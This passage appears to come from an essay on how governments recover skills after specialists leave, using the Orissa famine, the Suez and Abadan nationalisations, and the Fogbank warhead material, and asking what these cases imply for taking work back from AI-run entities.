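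The Crown inherited the chain of command from the Company. District officers reported to a commissioner, T. E. Ravenshaw, who reported to the Board of Revenue in Calcutta. The Board answered to Sir Cecil Beadon, the Lieutenant-Governor of Bengal. Three commissioners under George Campbell, a judge in Calcutta, conducted the official inquiry and reported in 1867. They found that warnings had gone up this chain and that officials had answered them, usually with a refusal.

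Ravenshaw was new to Orissa, and in the autumn of 1865 he believed that landlords and merchants were holding large stocks of rice. At the end of January 1866 he passed on a request to import rice into Puri, the southernmost district. The Board refused by telegraph, saying that ordinary trade would bring rice to Puri if prices justified it and that government interference could only do harm. The Board also told him to pay labourers on relief works in cash, which became useless to them as rice disappeared from the markets. Beadon toured Orissa in February, refused to regulate the price of grain, and left without ordering imports.

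This policy rested on Adam Smith's argument in *The Wealth of Nations* that a high price in a bad year makes people eat less and rewards merchants for bringing in more food, and that governments turn shortages into famines by interfering. The argument holds only if merchants can reach the place and hungry people have money. Officials who believed it could also misread the evidence, taking a rising price as a sign that the market was about to solve the problem and merchants' refusal to sell as proof that they had food in stock.

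By the end of May the authorities could no longer be sure of feeding even their prisoners and troops, and Beadon authorised imports just as the monsoon was about to close the coast. Ships had great difficulty landing rice, carts could not move it far inland, and floods in August ruined part of the new crop. The commissioners compared the people of Orissa to passengers on a ship without provisions. The usual estimate is that about a million people died, a third of the population. Some estimates from the time are nearer a quarter, and nobody can be sure because India had no general census until the 1870s.

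Several people could have overruled the Board. Beadon could have ordered rice at any time that winter. Sir John Lawrence, the Governor-General, considered imports but accepted advice against them from Beadon and his own council, and later regretted it. In London, Wood resigned in February 1866, and his successor, Lord de Grey, left office in the summer. Lord Cranborne, later prime minister as Lord Salisbury, replaced him and did nothing about the famine for about two months. He still blamed himself long afterwards. The best months for shipping had passed by the time he took office, but more rice could still have saved lives.

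Beadon's defenders replied that he had depended on local officials, who did not tell him clearly that the stocks had gone until it was nearly too late. Orissa had not had a comparable famine in living memory, and its land revenue system left officials with little direct knowledge of what villages grew or stored. The Government of India had agreed with the policy, and many officers worked hard at relief once they understood what was happening. These are good answers to a charge of indifference, but weaker answers to the charge that Beadon and the Board made no serious attempt to find out how much rice there was, when a mistake could kill many people and the season for correcting it was short.

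The Company's training was not solely to blame. Wood and Trevelyan had both been at the Treasury during the Irish famine of the 1840s, when the British government was likewise reluctant to interfere with the grain trade. An expert from London, like the one who had repaired the budget, might have given Orissa the same answer as the Board of Revenue.

In February 1866 the administration of Orissa was still running. Ravenshaw sent his reports, the Board answered them promptly, and relief officers paid their labourers in cash as instructed. An inspector checking attendance and procedure would have found little wrong. To correct the policy, someone had to get information from outside this chain of reporting, doubt a rule that everyone in it accepted, and have the authority to order ships. The Crown had inherited that authority along with the staff in 1858, but nobody used it until the end of May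 1866.

The same civil service did much better when Bihar's crops failed in 1873. Campbell was by then Lieutenant-Governor of Bengal, and the government bought several hundred thousand tons of rice, mostly from Burma. Few people starved. The later officials had a somewhat easier task, because Bihar had a railway and its harvest had not failed so completely, but the operation showed that the inherited staff could carry out relief on a large scale once their superiors decided on it. Critics thought it extravagant. In the famine of 1876–78 the government went back to stricter relief, and millions died.

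## Suez in 1956 and Abadan in 1951: the specialists leave

Most of the East India Company's officials stayed in their posts in 1858, but the foreign specialists at the Suez Canal and at the Abadan oil refinery in Iran left within months of nationalisation. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company on 26 July 1956 and lost most of its experienced pilots in one night in September, yet the next convoy set out less than three hours later. Iran nationalised its oil industry in the spring of 1951. The last British staff left Abadan that October, and Iran exported almost no oil for three years.

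Abadan stopped refining about two months before the last British engineers left, because Iran had already lost its customers and no tankers were coming to take the oil away. The two cases therefore only partly support the conclusion that a government can find new ship's pilots but not new refinery engineers.

### What a Suez pilot did

The canal ran for 103 miles between Port Said on the Mediterranean and Suez on the Red Sea. The Suez Canal Company, whose shareholders were mostly French and British, operated it from a head office in Paris under a concession due to expire in 1968. A pilot boarded each ship and gave the steering and engine orders while the captain looked on. The channel was too narrow for large vessels to pass each other except at a few wider places, so ships travelled in convoys.

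TIME's *Under New Management* describes a September 1956 trip through the canal by the Italian supertanker *Coraggio*. The ship was about as large as the canal could take. Her propellers turned within inches of the bottom and churned up mud, which made her swing from side to side. Her tanks were full of explosive gas from the last cargo. The helmsmen changed every hour because of the strain. The pilot, Ibrahim el Shiaty, had to judge each swing early enough to correct it before the ship touched the bank. Crosswinds and sandstorms could make the work harder. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's strict sense.

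The Canal Company hired pilots who could already handle ships and taught them the canal. Its requirements appear in *Printed papers on the political situation and military policy in Egypt*, a set of British official papers from the 1920s published by Qatar Digital Library. A candidate needed a deep-sea master's certificate, which qualified him to command an ocean-going ship. He also needed experience as commander or second in command of a large steamship, or in some other important post.

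It then promoted them slowly. Shiaty had spent 27 years at sea and ten on the canal, and was one of only three Egyptians to have reached the first-class rating. No Egyptian had reached the master's rating. Under these standards a newcomer needed years before he could pilot the largest ships, so a government that kept them could not have replaced the pilots in a few weeks.

In April 1923 the canal's pilots included 29 British, 26 French, 20 Greeks, 18 Italians and six Yugoslavs, according to papers in the Qatar Digital Library. By July 1956 the number of pilots had grown to about 200. The British and French were still the largest groups, but about 40 were now Egyptian, partly because the Canal Company had agreed in 1949 to hire more Egyptians.

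### Seven weeks to prepare

Egypt first tried to keep the staff by law. Sir Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, told the Commons that it had threatened employees with prison if they stopped work (Hansard, 1956). The new management also made demands of staff abroad. *Le Delegue de la Compagnie* (Gilstrap, 1995) draws on the papers of Claude Boillot, the Canal Company's representative in New York. At the end of July, Mahmoud Younes, who was running the takeover, sent Boillot a telegram telling the New York staff to report to Ismailia, the canal's headquarters in Egypt, or be counted as unwilling to go on working.

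Such threats can keep people at work for a time, but also give them a reason to leave as soon as they can. Captain James Peters, a British pilot with 18 years on the canal, said when he left, "We cannot work with a gun in our backs."

For seven weeks the British and French governments also wanted the pilots to stay. According to Eden, they twice asked the Canal Company to urge the pilots to remain, and it did. The first request covered a London conference of canal-using countries, and the second gave the Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, time to present the conference's plan for international control to the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Eden acknowledged that keeping the pilots at work had made it easier for Nasser to run the canal.

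The delay also gave Egypt time to recruit. While the old pilots were still working, TIME reported that two Egyptians were searching the Kiel Canal and other German waterways for new ones. If the old pilots had walked out in the last week of July, before Egypt had hired any replacements, canal traffic might well have stopped.

Nasser rejected the plan. On 12 September Eden announced an association of canal users that would employ its own pilots, coordinate traffic and collect the tolls. He added that the existing pilots had reached the limit of what anyone could ask of them.

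### The walkout

At midnight on Friday 14 September, 93 pilots left their jobs and the country. TIME's *Nasser Reacts* reports that Egypt still had 65 pilots, only 33 of them with experience of the canal. Dozens of others had been on leave in Europe and had not come back. Eden quoted a Swedish pilot who said that neither he nor his 60 colleagues there intended to return while Egypt ran the canal. Staff in other jobs went too. In Hansard (1957), a member of Parliament put the number of employees repatriated that September at 500, and a minister confirmed that 98 were British.

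Accounts differ on who brought about the walkout. According to newsreel commentary held by Learning on Screen, some pilots arriving at Orly airport in Paris said they had decided to leave "without any pressure from outside" because they had no confidence in a future under Nasser. According to EBSCO's reference article on the nationalisation, the Canal Company enticed them to quit. Eden denied that his government had withdrawn them, but the Labour MP Emrys Hughes later accused the Foreign Secretary of instigating the strike. More than one of these explanations may be true, since the pilots had their own reasons to go and by mid-September nobody they trusted was still asking them to stay.

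The first full convoy under the new arrangements left Port Said with 13 ships at half past two on Saturday morning. A second convoy, the largest in months with 29 ships, came up from the Red Sea on schedule in twelve hours. Nasser gave a medal to every pilot who made the trip. The Egyptians ran two convoys a day instead of three for a few days, then returned to three.

TIME counted 2,432 ships through the canal in the eight weeks after the seizure, 301 of them in the week after the walkout. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the traffic before the pilots left, which can be compared with the week after. The table also includes the Canal Company's last full year and TIME's figure for 1962.

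| Period | Who piloted | Ships | Ships per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | The Canal Company's pilots | about 14,700 | 40 |
| Seven weeks from 26 July 1956 | Mostly the same pilots, under Egyptian control | 2,131 | about 43 |
| The week after the walkout | The pilots who stayed and new recruits | 301 | 43 |
| 1962 | The Egyptian authority's pilots | 18,518 | 51 |

Traffic hardly changed in the week when Egypt lost nearly three-quarters of its experienced pilots. Perfect weather on the first day made the work a little easier, as did the diversion of some British and French ships round the Cape of Good Hope. The remaining pilots could not have kept up this pace for long. With 43 ships a day and 65 pilots, each man had to take a ship through on about two days out of three. "It's really killing, this work," Shiaty told TIME's correspondent during his third full-length trip in five days. His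 next ship was due at dawn.

### How Egypt replaced them

Few pilots stayed, but by the Canal Company's standards, seven of those available could handle the biggest ships. These three Egyptians and four Greeks could take the difficult tankers, leave smaller vessels to less experienced colleagues, and teach newcomers. On the *Coraggio*, Shiaty explained each manoeuvre to Captain Helmut Wilters, a former Kiel Canal pilot who stood beside him taking notes. Wilters already knew how to take large ships through a narrow channel, so he only had to learn how Suez differed.

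He was one of 50 to 60 foreign volunteers in training. By the weekend of the walkout, 15 men had come from the Soviet Union and four from Yugoslavia. British Movietone News' *Canal Zone* (1956) showed the first Soviet pilots arriving. Egypt also planned to put 60 more of its own pilots to work after only a month's training. With the 65 pilots already available, these recruits would have brought the force to about 180, close to its old size, within weeks.

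The convoys helped too. A pilot had to hold his speed and keep his distance from the ship ahead, but he did not have to decide where to meet oncoming traffic, because staff ashore had set that in the timetable. The authority could also run fewer convoys while it was short of pilots. Beginners can take up work more easily in a function that managers can slow down and divide into easier and harder jobs than in many others.

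Egypt accepted a lower standard of training and a greater risk of accidents. Insurers raised their rates for ships using the canal by 150 per cent. One bad grounding could have closed the channel for days, and the newcomers might not have coped with a long run of storms in September. Neither happened, so the episode cannot show how much margin for error the Egyptians had.

Their first test lasted less than seven weeks, because Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt at the end of October. According to City AM's *On this day* (2026), Egyptian forces blocked the canal on 31 October by scuttling 47 vessels, and it reopened on 24 April 1957. A United Nations salvage operation cleared the wrecks, largely with Dutch and Danish crews. Egypt relied on other foreign specialists for a job it could not have done quickly by itself. The Imperial War Museums note that the settlement left Egypt with ownership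 of the canal, and the new authority's pilots went back to work.

### How the predictions fared

Six and a half years after Nasser seized the canal, TIME judged that his opponents in Europe had been wrong to predict that it would silt up and that untrained Egyptians would never steer ships through it safely. Egypt had deepened the canal enough for most of the world's tankers and had built bypasses that let convoys use it more efficiently. Traffic in 1962 was about a quarter higher than in the Canal Company's last full year.

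The prediction about silt deserved to be taken seriously. Eden had told the Commons that the canal would need at least £100 million of investment, and a government short of money might have neglected the dredging while it celebrated the pilots. A canal can seem to work normally for years while its channel fills with silt. Egypt paid for the work, partly with a 1959 World Bank loan.

In May 1958 Hughes asked the government how the canal was running, since people had said two years earlier that it could not run without British pilots. He said more ships were now using it. The minister, David Ormsby-Gore, did not dispute this and replied that he knew of no British pilots who wanted to work for the Egyptian management (Hansard, 1958).

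The forecasters had some good evidence. Very few Egyptians held the higher ratings, and the ratings measured a real skill. But the forecasters mistook the Canal Company's rules for promotion for the minimum needed to keep ships moving. An employer with plenty of applicants and no emergency has good reason to train people for longer than the job requires, and long training also protects the positions of existing staff. When a government asks an incumbent how long its staff would take to replace, the incumbent is therefore likely to overestimate.

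### Iran's engineers before 1951

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, majority-owned by the British government, produced oil in south-west Iran and refined it at Abadan, at the head of the Persian Gulf. *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51*, by the Foreign Office historian Rohan Butler, calls Abadan the most modern refinery in the world and Britain's largest single overseas investment. Senior officials received it as a secret report in March 1962. According to FCDO Historians' *What the Butler saw* (2022), the loss of the refinery exposed weaknesses in Britain's Middle Eastern policy and in its handling of crises.

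Iranians had long complained that Anglo-Iranian kept the best posts for foreigners. Its 1933 concession required it to plan a yearly reduction in non-Iranian staff and spend £10,000 a year training Iranians in Britain for the oil industry. The company opened a technical institute at Abadan in 1939 and sent some students to British universities. By 1951 it had trained many skilled Iranian workers and a smaller number of engineers. But British staff still held most of the senior technical and managerial posts, so few Iranians had practised coordinating the whole refinery.

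Some Iranian leaders took this lack of experience seriously. General Ali Razmara, prime minister from June 1950, supported a revised agreement with Anglo-Iranian and warned shortly before his death that Iran did not have the skills to run the industry alone. The Annual Register (1952), whose contributor on Iran was a former British ambassador there, records that he met determined opposition. An Islamist militant assassinated him on 7 March 1951. Parliament nationalised the industry within weeks, and Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign for nationalisation, became prime minister.

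Mossadegh's supporters expected to hire technicians from other countries and train Iranians to succeed them, much as Nasser would five years later. They also assumed that a world short of oil would have to buy from Iran. The staffing plan turned out badly because that assumption was wrong.

### The refinery stops

A refinery heats crude oil and separates it by boiling point in distillation columns. Further units turn the heavier parts into petrol and other products. Operators can run some of these units and leave others idle, as long as they have steam, electricity, cooling water and somewhere to put the products. Abadan exported most of its output, so it had to stop once its storage tanks were full.

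In June 1951 the board of the new National Iranian Oil Company arrived in the region to take charge. It told the captains of tankers loading at Abadan to sign receipts acknowledging that the oil belonged to Iran. Anglo-Iranian refused and sent its tankers away. As the storage tanks filled, the British staff cut production, and at the end of July they shut the refinery down, before anyone had needed to find out whether Iranians could run it by themselves.

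Iran had offered to keep the British staff on their existing terms, much as the Crown had done with the officials in India, but the staff refused to work for the national company. They needed the jobs less than the officials in India had, because Anglo-Iranian still existed and, with oil interests in Kuwait and Iraq and refineries elsewhere, could find other work for many of them.

On 26 August the last British, Indian and Pakistani technicians left the oilfields. *Withdrawal of Britons*, a newspaper report of that day in the Papers Past archive, says that 360 British employees remained at Abadan as a skeleton staff for the refinery, and that there was no sign of anyone from the Iranian oil board to take charge of the fields. At the end of September Mossadegh's government ordered the remaining British employees to leave, and they went in the first days of October.

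The British consulate did not think the specialists were leaving for good. It wished them "a well-deserved leave, and a speedy return" in a message reproduced in The Mossadegh Project's *Text of Premier Mossadegh's Order (Sept. 1951)*. If the British were right that Iran could not manage without them, they had good reason to expect an invitation back. That October, a returning oil man told a newsreel interviewer that the Iranians could not run the refinery without British engineers, according to The Mossadegh Project's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Company*.

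### What Iranians kept running

The Iranian staff kept Abadan's power and water supplies going. They restarted part of the refinery to make fuel for the home market. They also ran the much smaller refinery at Kermanshah, which supplied western Iran, and the country did not run out of petrol or paraffin.

Production nevertheless collapsed. Iran pumped about 660,000 barrels of oil a day in 1950 and roughly half that in 1951. In both 1952 and 1953 it pumped fewer than 30,000 barrels a day, roughly what the country itself consumed. Output rose to about 60,000 barrels a day in 1954, when exports resumed near the end of the year.

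The fall wrecked the government's finances. Oil had paid most of the Iranian state's running costs, according to TIME's *Darkness in Abadan*, and the cabinet announced spending cuts as soon as Mossadegh had left for New York to argue his case at the United Nations. Britain also blocked Iran's access to its money in British banks. The government would have found it hard to pay foreign engineers even if they had been free to come.

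### Lack of skill or lack of buyers?

Many British officials and oil men blamed the collapse on a shortage of skill. Most later historians give more weight to the boycott, though they disagree about how much Iranian engineers could have raised output without it.

Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone who bought or carried Iranian oil, which it called stolen. The other large oil companies did not want their host governments to copy Iran, and they owned or chartered most of the tankers Iran could have used. They also raised production in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, so buyers did not run short. In the summer of 1952 the Royal Navy forced the *Rose Mary*, an Italian-chartered tanker carrying Iranian oil, into the British port of Aden, where Anglo-Iranian claimed the cargo in court. A few Italian and Japanese buyers got shipments home in 1953, and courts in their countries refused to take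 the oil from them. But these cargoes were tiny compared with Iran's former exports.

The order of events is the best evidence that the boycott was to blame. Tankers stopped coming in June 1951, the refinery closed in July, and the last British staff left in October. Lack of Iranian skill cannot explain the shutdown, because British engineers carried it out. It also cannot easily explain why production then settled close to home demand, since engineers struggling with the equipment would probably have fallen short of that level at least some of the time.

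Nobody knows how Iranian engineers would have coped with a full set of orders. Running a few distillation units for the home market is much easier than running the whole refinery, including its units for aviation fuel and other specialised products, to a foreign customer's specification. At full output, equipment would have broken down more often, and repairs would have needed parts from abroad. Without the boycott, Iran might have exported a good deal of crude oil fairly soon and refined products more slowly. The skills gap limited how much Iran could produce, but sales were so low that the country never reached that limit.

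The boycott also worsened the shortage of skilled staff. Iran looked for technicians in the United States, Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands, Pakistan and West Germany, but all six governments refused to make them available. Only Italy agreed. Many of the engineers Iran wanted worked for companies that were helping to enforce the boycott. An experienced refinery manager who went to Abadan could reasonably fear that no large oil company would employ him again.

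### The consortium of 1954

American and British intelligence services helped overthrow Mossadegh in August 1953. His successor, General Fazlollah Zahedi, needed oil revenue but could not simply invite Anglo-Iranian back. Within days of taking power, he warned the American ambassador that an unfair oil settlement would outrage Iranians and bring him down, according to *Divvying Up the Loot*, a Mossadegh Project timeline that relies on American diplomatic documents.

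The 1954 agreement therefore separated ownership from operation. The National Iranian Oil Company kept title to the oil and the installations. A consortium of foreign companies ran the main fields and the Abadan refinery through two operating companies registered in the Netherlands, and bought the output. Anglo-Iranian, soon renamed British Petroleum, held 40 per cent of the consortium, American companies another 40 per cent, Royal Dutch Shell 14 per cent and a French company 6 per cent. Iran appointed two of the seven directors of each operating company. The national company kept running the smaller field and refinery in the west and selling fuel inside the country, both of which it had shown it could do.

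When engineers from the oil companies inspected Abadan in 1954, they found it in better condition than many of them had expected. This suggests the Iranian staff had maintained it competently, although idle equipment also wears less. Exports resumed that autumn, but Iranian production did not pass its 1950 level until 1957. Other countries had taken Iran's place in the market, and the consortium's members had to make room for Iranian oil by holding back supplies they controlled elsewhere.

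Tension between workers and management continued in the refinery after foreign managers returned. *Resource Imperialism and Resistance*, a study of the oil workers after nationalisation, describes how management used both repression and social engineering to keep order. The British government saw Abadan as a chance to restore its prestige in the Gulf. Iran had won legal title to its oil industry, but foreign companies again operated most of it and controlled its sales.

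### Where replacements can come from

Three differences between the cases matter for any government that expects to lose its specialists.

| | Suez, 1956 | Abadan, 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people who stayed | 33 pilots who knew the canal, seven of them qualified for the largest ships | Many Iranian workers and some engineers, few with experience of managing the whole refinery |
| Replacements from elsewhere | Pilots from several countries, some already there on the day of the walkout | Almost none, because most governments Iran approached withheld technicians |
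| Supplies and customers | Shipowners kept coming because the Cape route was slow and expensive | Buyers turned to other countries' oil, and few tankers would call |

Iran had far more trained staff than Egypt. But seven highly skilled pilots could keep tankers moving through the canal and train others, because each ship was a separate job. A refinery's units depend on one another, so it also needs people who understand how a fault in one will affect the rest. Iran had fewer of these people, and the shutdown kept it from training more on the job.

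Customers made the larger difference. Britain and France would have liked to punish Egypt by rerouting their ships, but Eden had to tell the Commons that there were not enough tankers. The Canal Company could do little except fight over the tolls. Gilstrap relates that Boillot set up an account with J.P. Morgan so that American shipowners could keep paying the old management. In mid-September about 60 per cent of tolls were still going to the old company or into blocked accounts. Egypt let the ships through anyway. It went without some of its income for a while, but its pilots got the daily practice that Abadan's engineers never had.

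Outside experts can replace those who leave if other organisations employ people in similar work, those people are free to come, and someone is there to teach them the local details. Egypt met all three conditions for pilots. Iran might have had people to teach the local details, but the boycott meant that outside experts were not free to come. Even when many people worldwide have the skills a country needs, it may be unable to hire them if a few firms employ nearly all of them.

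In 1956 Egypt's recruiters went to Kiel because German pilots took ships through a canal there every day. A government that took a canal back from an AI-run entity could not recruit pilots this way if AI systems also did the work in Kiel.

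## Fogbank: remaking a material nobody remembered how to make

In 2000, the United States decided to resume making a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in some of its nuclear warheads. The people who knew how to make it had worked for the government in the 1980s, and nearly all of them had since retired or left. Egypt could look for canal pilots in Kiel, but the United States had nowhere similar to look for replacements. The government had stopped production because it did not expect to need more Fogbank, not because a company had taken over the work or staff had walked out in protest.

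The fullest public account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the unclassified version of a secret report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is responsible for the warhead's design, published a short history the same year in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes and summarises that article.

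### What was left in 2000

Workers at Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until 1989, when they finished the last W76, a warhead the Navy carries on its submarine missiles. The government closed the Fogbank facility in the early 1990s and later dismantled it. It also stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992 and chose to refurbish its old warheads instead of designing new ones. In 2000 it turned to the W76, and the refurbished warheads needed new Fogbank.

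Since nobody could test a refurbished warhead by exploding it, changing as little as possible was safest. The Navy strongly preferred Fogbank to any substitute because warheads containing it had passed nuclear tests. The engineers therefore had to reproduce the original material, which is a stricter requirement than making a good one.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the warheads, knew from the start that remaking Fogbank would be among the programme's highest risks. According to GAO, the agency had few records of the process and almost no staff who had worked on it. The only old building left was a pilot plant, with a few machines that could make small quantities for tests.

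NNSA planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant during construction, and to develop an alternative material that was easier to make. The plan was sensible, but NNSA carried out none of its three parts as intended.

The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, so the site also lacked recent experience of building one. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments, and then disagreed with NNSA about which safety rules applied. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction and could not settle the dispute. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and resumed in 2004. NNSA dropped the alternative material almost at once, partly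 because it could not yet show with computer models that the material would behave exactly like Fogbank, and partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

| Step | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New plant begins operating | March 2005 | About a year late |
| Time to relearn the process | Two years | One year |
| First refurbished warhead | September 2007 | September 2008 |
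| Navy begins replacing its old warheads | April 2008 | Postponed to April 2009 |

In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which gave the material priority at the laboratories and plants, but they still missed the September deadline.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on solving the production problems and $23 million on reviving the alternative material. The other $24 million went to keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby for a year, partly to maintain technicians' skills while they had nothing to assemble. Some accounts give a total of $92 million, which counts the alternative material twice.

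### The impurity

The engineers had reconstructed the process from the historical records, but the Fogbank their new plant produced caused problems because it was purer than the original.

In the 1980s, the purification step left some of an impurity in the material, and a later stage of production depended on it. Modern cleaning removed more of the impurity. The original makers had never tested for it or controlled it because they did not know it mattered. They had recorded production failures similar to the new team's, but not the cause. Once the new team understood the cause, it worked out how much of the impurity the material needed, added it deliberately and monitored the amount.

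A complete archive would therefore have been useful but not sufficient. Even if it had listed every step the original makers knew they were taking, an engineer reading it would have had no reason to think that better cleaning could do harm. Following the old method exactly might have reproduced the impurity by accident, but the new plant had to meet modern health and safety requirements, so the engineers could not simply copy the old one.

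The retired staff might have recognised a bad batch sooner, or remembered what they had tried when similar batches failed, but they could not have named the cause, because the original makers never knew it, even tacitly. The process worked because an old plant and an old method happened to suit each other. In 1858 Parliament let existing rules and routines in India continue until someone changed them, which also protected any arrangements of this kind that nobody could have listed in advance.

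### How much of the delay came from forgetting?

NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In a set of questions and answers issued in August 2009 and reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it wrote that it "did not lose the recipe", that starting production of any complex material is hard, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. It conceded that retirements had made the job more difficult. The denial is hard to reconcile with GAO's findings about the records and staff, or with the title of Los Alamos's own article, "Lost Knowledge Regained". NNSA may still have been right in a narrow sense, since the engineers did have a recipe, but the recipe left out something that the people who wrote it had not known about.

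The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and management mattered at least as much as lost knowledge, and the dates support this. The new plant must have opened around spring 2006, and NNSA said it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. Relearning the process at full scale therefore took about two years, the time NNSA had originally allowed. If the plant had opened on time, the programme might have met its deadline despite the impurity.

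Another critique, Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, concludes that the government only had to give Fogbank some emphasis. The group opposes new warheads and points out that their supporters had cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to design them. The group is right that the problem was solvable, and steadier funding for the pilot plant would probably have helped. But the Code Blue gave Fogbank plenty of emphasis in 2007 and still failed to deliver it by September. The engineers also needed time to make batches, test them and find out what was wrong.

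They had that time because the old warheads stayed in service, with the Navy replacing some ageing parts while it waited. NNSA was luckier still with the B61 bomb, which it was refurbishing in the same years. The bomb needed a plastic that the agency no longer made, and NNSA tried and failed to develop a better one. The military then dropped the requirement that had ruled out the original plastic, and NNSA took what it needed from bombs it was dismantling. A government that reclaimed a port or a payment system would have no old stock of the service to draw on while its staff learned.

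### Can a country forget how to build a weapon?

Five years before NNSA decided to make Fogbank again, two social scientists at the University of Edinburgh argued that a country could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, disputed the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They accepted that textbook physics would survive, but argued that designing and building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which exists only in people. If design work stops and the designers die without training successors, that knowledge is lost. Anyone who wanted nuclear weapons afterwards would have to reinvent them, even with the documents to hand.

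Mackenzie and Spinardi's historical evidence shows that copying the atomic bomb was surprisingly slow. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, begins with the wartime American project. Its physicists had expected the design work at Los Alamos to be so easy that one advised a colleague not to bother joining, yet the laboratory needed several thousand staff. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to create it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project.

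The two researchers also interviewed American weapons designers, who by then used computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that the work still needed human judgement. No more than a few dozen people in the country had full experience of the work, and their number was falling fast.

MacKenzie and Spinardi claim only that weapons would be uninvented in "an important (though qualified) sense". They concede that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. The same qualification applies to public services, where a state might soon run a basic version of a function but take years to recover the full one.

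The usual reply is that relearning goes faster than discovery because people know the thing can be done. The first team may spend years on approaches that cannot work, and has to keep persuading its backers that success is possible. A later team may also have part of the recipe, examples of the finished product and better instruments.

The Soviet and British delays do not refute this. Both countries had to build an industry as well as a bomb, and the Soviet Union did so after a devastating war, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. A fair test would compare the effort needed to solve the same problem twice with similar resources, which elapsed years do not measure. The delays do show that copying can be slow even when the copier has a good description and knows it can be done.

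Fogbank would be closer to a fair test if anyone had published how long the original makers took to develop it. Knowing that it could be made had mixed effects. This gave NNSA good reason to persist when its batches failed in 2007, but it had also encouraged the agency to drop the alternative material in 2000. In a review of an earlier refurbishment, which GAO quotes, NNSA warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

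Other scholars have since treated this kind of forgetting as something a government might want. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes a weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and argues that unravelling it, including its tacit knowledge, makes disarmament harder to reverse. A state that expects to reclaim a function one day would instead need to preserve all of these, even while someone else does the work.

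Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it now preserves, protects and teaches what its weapons staff know. Two employees are helping to index the archive of Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant in Colorado. The laboratory reports that the work is already saving money, although it will take several more years. The need to remake old materials is likely to recur. According to The War Zone, a GAO official told Congress in 2020 that future warheads would require explosives that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

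### What carries over to work done by AI

MSDN Magazine (2016), a Microsoft publication for software developers, used Fogbank to explain why an abandoned software project is hard to revive. Knowledge of a project's context starts to fade almost as soon as work stops, and faster once the team disperses. The magazine recommends writing "revival documentation" on how to set up and configure the system, but acknowledges that even extensive documentation will miss things.

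An AI-run entity would probably leave much fuller records than Y-12 did, because software can log every order, message and payment. But the logs could still omit the reason the operation worked. Suppose an AI system schedules home-care nurses' visits using a database in which some patients appear twice. These tend to be patients who have moved recently and need longer visits, and the system has learned, without anyone noticing, to allow more time for patients with duplicate entries. After a takeover, the ministry removes the duplicates, and the nurses start running late. The logs don't reveal the cause, because they show the system consulting the database just as it did before.

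Removing the duplicates was a reasonable improvement, like the new cleaning process at Y-12. Asking the system why its schedules used to work might not help much, because a language model can give a fluent explanation that does not match how it made a decision. Officials could easily mistake that explanation for a record.

But a state with a working copy of the system would have a great advantage over the Fogbank engineers, who could not rerun the 1980s plant with one thing changed. Officials could run the copy on last year's patients, once with the duplicates and once without, and compare the two schedules. They could test hundreds of other changes this way before altering the live service, even after experienced staff had retired. These experiments are more useful than interviews for finding something that nobody knew about, since an interview can only draw out what someone already knows.

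This advantage depends on having the model weights and the computers to run them, which a departing operator may not leave behind. A copy of the model also leaves out what surrounded it, such as the nurses who know which patients never hear the doorbell. And officials have to suspect a problem before they test for it. The Fogbank team investigated because its batches failed, whereas a public service can get slightly worse for months before anyone looks for a cause. Even if an experiment succeeded, the ministry would learn only what the system depends on. Its staff would still need practice before they could do the scheduling themselves.

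## Do people keep the skill when a machine does the work?

A state can reclaim a function from an AI-run entity much more easily if the people who used to do the work still know how. Researchers have begun to measure how people perform unaided after working with AI. Some studies found a loss of skill and others found none, and the signs of loss are clearer for beginners than for experienced staff. Nearly all the participants had worked with AI for between a few minutes and a few months. Nobody has yet measured what happens to a profession after AI has done its work for ten years.

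### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, growths in the lining of the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems now help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres switched it on for some days and off for others, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than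 2,000 colonoscopies.

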